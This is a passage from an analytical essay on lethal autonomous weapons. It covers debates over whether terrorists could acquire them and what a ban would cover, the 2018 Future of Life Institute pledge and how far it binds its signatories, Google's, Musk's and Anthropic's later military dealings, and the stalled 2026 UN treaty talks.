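Scharre wrote that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as governments cannot stop them from driving cars into crowds. But he doubted that they could get military-grade weapons or organise an attack on the film's scale. Russell, by contrast, expects mass-produced weapons to leak onto the arms market.

This part of the dispute has hardly been tested. Governments have few autonomous micro-drones, if any, so terrorist groups have little to steal or buy. The nearest evidence concerns components. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), the Russian drone that killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia ran on a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale. A large state can get around export restrictions more easily than a terrorist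 group can, but the case suggests that controls on general-purpose electronics would do little to keep such weapons scarce.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre pointed to two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other with three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate. But he thought it unlikely that any such group would reach a scale at which it made sense to speak of weapons of mass destruction, and so far none has. For comparison, the film's attackers kill more than 8,000 students, which would take some 600 times as many drones as the Syrian attack even if each drone killed one.

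Choussat thinks it will not hold indefinitely. He expects autonomous drones to appeal most to rogue states, which want a deterrent against stronger enemies, and to reach terrorists through smuggling or state sponsors. Readers of his essay objected that a group that only wanted to kill many civilians has simpler ways to do it. They also argued that integrating existing parts is still a hard engineering problem that takes repeated testing, and that terrorist groups tend to have few good engineers and to be watched by intelligence services. A weak state, they added, might keep such drones to deter an invasion and never use them.

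Choussat replied that drones would let a small group threaten far more people than its other options would, and that the group would not have to do the engineering once major militaries were mass-producing the weapons. The objections are strong if a group has to start from nothing but much weaker if it can get finished weapons from a state, so the risk depends heavily on whether states build them.

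### What a ban would cover

Scharre's fifth objection was that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons at home and might not even prohibit the drones in the film, because these are "fairly discriminate". The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* likewise noted that the film's drones seem to tell their targets apart, as the laws of war require.

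Russell, like Scharre, does not expect a treaty to stop home-made weapons, but he thinks a ban would still be worth having. He and his co-authors replied that Scharre's view of bans as ineffective or counterproductive was inconsistent with the historical record. Their best example is the chemical weapons treaty. Mind Matters cites Syria's violations of it to argue that treaties are only of use "among the honorable", but Russell's argument depends only on a treaty preventing mass production, which this one has done.

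Russell credits part of that success to moral simplicity. The treaty forbids even irritant chemicals in war, although many countries let their police use them. Human Rights Watch (2020) adds that the stigma a treaty creates can influence armed groups and states that never joined.

By 2024 Scharre himself wrote that governments had had "relative success" in banning chemical and biological weapons. He now argued against a complete ban because he thought autonomous weapons were too valuable for the great powers to give up, and a ban without those powers would be "meaningless". This is a better objection than the one about home-made weapons, because great powers that stayed out of a ban could keep making the weapons in their factories.

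His point about discriminate weapons treats two tests as one. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, whereas the open letter called for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. A drone could pass the first test and fail the second. Still, the film includes a case that is hard to judge by the second test. If someone loads a senator's photograph into a drone, a government could say that a human chose the target and the machine only found him, much as a cruise missile flies to a building that a person has picked. It would be harder to say this of a drone that looks for any man of a certain age, because the machine picks the individual.

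A rule based on size would avoid this difficulty. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including AI researchers, diplomats and military experts, to his house in Boston. They made no progress at first, but then began to consider a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out small antipersonnel weapons, however well they selected their targets.

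The idea had a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had devised a bullet that exploded inside its victim, and Russian diplomats, fearing an arms race, called a conference that banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell says states still more or less observe the ban. A similar rule for drones could eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction while letting the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The governments whose opposition Scharre considered fatal would therefore have to give up much less.

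Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. He also expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit with cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market to emerge. Choussat's account of drone production suggests that inspectors would also have no obvious point at which to intervene, because small drones have so many legitimate uses.

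Scharre proposed a different partial ban in *Foreign Affairs*, on autonomous weapons that target people, though he still thought a complete ban was probably futile. He argued that software would struggle to tell a fighter with a rifle from a farmer protecting his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one, and that the harm these weapons could do far exceeded their military value. FLI had asked for the same prohibition in 2021. Scharre also warned that the window for regulation was "closing fast", the words Russell had used at the end of *Slaughterbots*.

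Neither proposal would necessarily have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people but was apparently aiming at a petrol station. Scharre suggested a separate rule for weapons like that. A human would need enough information about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack was lawful, and the weapon could operate only within a limited area, for a limited time and against limited targets.

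## The 2018 pledge and what signatories and governments did next

On 18 July 2018 Tegmark announced the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm, the annual conference where Russell and Walsh had released the open letter three years earlier. The letter had only asked governments to act, and Russell had pointed out that someone who signed it could still work on AI weapons without contradicting themselves. The pledge's signatories also promise that they themselves will "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

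### The company founders' letter of 2017

In August 2017, the year before the pledge, Walsh released a letter to the UN from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, according to IEEE Spectrum. Until then, only one company, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute. The founders included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Most of the others ran small firms.

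The founders wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology for weapons. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and urged states to work harder at the new expert talks. The first meeting was due to start the day the letter was released, but it was cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions.

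The founders implored states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but did not ask for a ban. The accompanying press release did call for one, as Fortune (2017) noted. The founders also promised nothing about their own products.

### What the pledge says and who signed it

The signatories argue on moral grounds that machines should not decide to take a life, because other people, or nobody, would then be to blame for the death. They also argue, on practical grounds, that lethal autonomous weapons would destabilise every country, because they make killing less risky, easier and harder to trace, especially when combined with surveillance data.

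The pledge also states that these weapons differ a good deal from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage an arms race in them. At the launch, however, Tegmark called the weapons "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and said that governments should deal with them in the same way (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). If the tools for managing such an arms race don't exist yet, the treaties on older weapons are a less complete model than he implied.

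Conn explains that the pledge does not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. The test is whether the weapon kills people, as Russell had argued, and the pledge drops the letter's troublesome word "offensive". It therefore covers a sentry gun that shoots people without anyone's approval.

At the launch, FLI counted 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and over 160 organisations from 36 countries. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* puts the number of organisations at more than 170, and DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a notice from a US Defense Department information centre, puts it at nearly 300. The list stayed open, which probably explains most of the difference.

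The best-known organisation to sign the pledge is Google DeepMind, whose three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, also signed as individuals. So did Musk, Bengio, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, along with many ordinary Google engineers. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because some, such as the Sisters of St. Francis and the Canadian Unitarians for Social Justice, were never likely to build weapons, and no major arms manufacturer signed.

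### How much the pledge binds anyone

Nobody monitors the signatories, and the pledge has no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for withdrawing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Bengio expected the pledge to work through public opinion, by shaming those who develop autonomous weapons.

Shame had already had some effect that year. Dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm on AI-based missiles. According to *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge* (Meyer, 2018), the university denied that it was working on killer robots and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". But a university depends on other academics for its collaborations and reputation, so it is much less clear that a company with a large defence contract would give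 way to the same pressure.

Shaming also requires people to agree on what counts as a violation, and the pledge's word "support" makes that difficult. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. That work did not break the pledge if people still chose every target, but autonomous weapons also need software that finds vehicles and people in video. A company that sells a general-purpose model to an army may not know which of these uses it is supporting. The signatories called on everyone to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable military uses of AI, but they ruled out only one use and did not say how far back along the supply chain the rule applies.

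It is also unclear whom some signatures bind. DeepMind signed, but its owner, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not. A subsidiary's promise does not normally bind its parent, and DeepMind could hardly stop Google from selling a model DeepMind had built. Dean signed only on his own behalf.

Musk also signed as an individual, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla is on the list. His signature may still cover more than DeepMind's does, because he runs the companies. If SpaceX built a lethal autonomous weapon under his direction, he could not plausibly deny having participated in or supported its development.

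### Google after the pledge

Google published its own AI principles in 2018. They listed technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported on 4 February that Google had removed the passage. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also removed a promise about surveillance.

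Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the list of forbidden applications with commitments to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

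None of this broke the pledge, which rules out only lethal autonomous weapons and leaves signatories free to work on surveillance or on weapons under human control. Google dropped its own rule against weapons, which is not the same as building them. The change still matters because the old principles bound the whole company, unlike the pledge.

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that would let commanders direct autonomous drone swarms by voice. Google entered and was among the successful applicants, but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective,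 according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

Then in April Google extended its Pentagon contract to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. The contract permits use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Since no treaty specifically prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, that phrase by itself would not exclude them. The contract could therefore lead to a breach of the pledge, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Gemini in such a weapon.

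### Musk's companies and the drone contest

Musk's case comes closest to the pledge's wording. In February 2026, Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered the same contest. She cited people familiar with the matter who asked not to be named. Neither company responded to her requests for comment, so Musk has given no explanation.

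The contest has five phases, starting with software for coordinating drones and then tests with real drones. Later phases call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defence official said in January that how people and machines interact would directly affect how lethal the systems are, which suggests offensive use. Other bidders included OpenAI's technology in their bids, but OpenAI limited its part to turning commanders' words into digital instructions and kept out of targeting and weapons integration. Manson's sources expected SpaceX and xAI to work on the whole project.

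Whether Musk broke his promise depends on whether a person or the swarm chooses the targets, which is unclear from the public description of the contest. A swarm that flew itself to a target named by a commander would resemble a complex cruise missile. But if it found and attacked people on its own, Musk's companies would be helping to develop the kind of weapon he had promised not to support. Even in the first case, he has moved a long way from his position in 2015, when he signed a letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons.

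Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was founded after the pledge and is not among its organisational signatories. In early 2026 it was in dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it placed on military use of its models, including use in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with the company. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal for the drone contest while the negotiations were going on. Presumably it thought it could contribute something that stayed within its limits. If so, entering the contest does not prove that a company has agreed to build weapons that choose which people to attack.

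Anthropic also faced consequences for refusing to let a customer do something its limits ruled out, whereas the pledge never had such consequences for anyone. But in a statement on 27 February 2026, Tegmark said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to turn the limits into law. The pledge's signatories likewise say they are binding themselves because laws are absent.

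### The treaty talks from 2017 to 2026

The CCW's expert group finally met in November 2017 and agreed to keep talking. Russell told Crowder that this was "a small victory", because any state could have stopped the process. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration on human control, but it gained little momentum. In 2019 the states adopted guiding principles, which were also non-binding.

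Support for new law grew in the meantime. The number of states that wanted a ban rose from 19 at the end of 2016 to 26, including China, by April 2018. By the middle of the November 2026 Review Conference, 98 states wanted a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because a binding agreement could restrict autonomous weapons without banning them all. Still, 98 states are more than three quarters of the 128 that belong to the convention.

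UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In early September, well before the conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted they would reach agreement. The expert group adopted a much weakened report that month.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. On the first day, 16 November, Russia held up proceedings by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

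*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the wording he records shows how the majority's proposal shrank.

| Stage of the conference | Task proposed for the next talks |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
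| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", chiefly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

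By 2 am, the majority had already given up the promise of a binding treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding, and the consensus rule gives every member a veto over the result.

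### Why the opponents refused

Around 100 countries backed binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The simplest explanation is military advantage. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. Russell had suspected something similar of the Americans in Geneva in 2015.

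Governments usually give other reasons in public. In 2017 Russia said it worried that a treaty would interfere with peaceful uses of AI. Russell called this "kind of nonsense", because the biological weapons treaty has not stopped anyone from doing biology. The comparison is reasonable for research, but a treaty that required inspections or customer checks could burden companies that make civilian drones.

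A more serious argument is that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm whatever weapon they use, so on this view states need to apply the existing rules, not write new ones. The argument influenced the drafts in Geneva, one of which had the new agreement mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

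Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the existing rules are "the bare minimum". She said that a commander remains responsible for an attack and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. The opponents could accept her point about commanders, since it means the law already assigns responsibility to someone. It is harder for them to explain how a commander who doesn't know what the weapon will attack can judge in advance that the attack is lawful.

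The existing-law argument also leaves out most of what the 2015 signatories feared. Humanitarian law regulates how armies fight, but it does not limit how many lawful weapons a state may manufacture, and it does little to keep them off the black market. A person mainly worried about battlefield errors could reasonably think better enforcement is enough, but anyone who accepts Russell's argument about scale would still want a treaty that stops mass production.

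### The outcome and Russell's forecast

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. Tegmark called it an "empty agreement" and complained that states thought it was enough "to just talk about the issue" while the weapons "enable atrocities".

Løvold concluded that states serious about new law would have to pursue it outside the CCW. The convention's record gives him some support. It has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A separate treaty would free the majority from the Russian and American vetoes, but Russia and the United States would probably not join it, and Scharre considered that kind of ban meaningless.

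In December 2017 Russell had put the odds of a ban within the next decade at "less than 50/50". That decade ends in December 2027, and the new CCW talks have until 2028 to produce a text that may not bind anyone. There will be no ban before the decade ends unless a group of states negotiates a treaty elsewhere unusually quickly. Russell was right not to expect quick success from a campaign he was helping to lead, though one outcome can't show whether his odds were well judged.

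He had also said that states might instead adopt policies like the Pentagon's, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and notify one another of new weapons. He thought this might amount to an informal moratorium and give them time to negotiate a treaty, perhaps one that banned only antipersonnel weapons. He seems to have been too hopeful about the moratorium, since the reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine make it hard to say that one exists.
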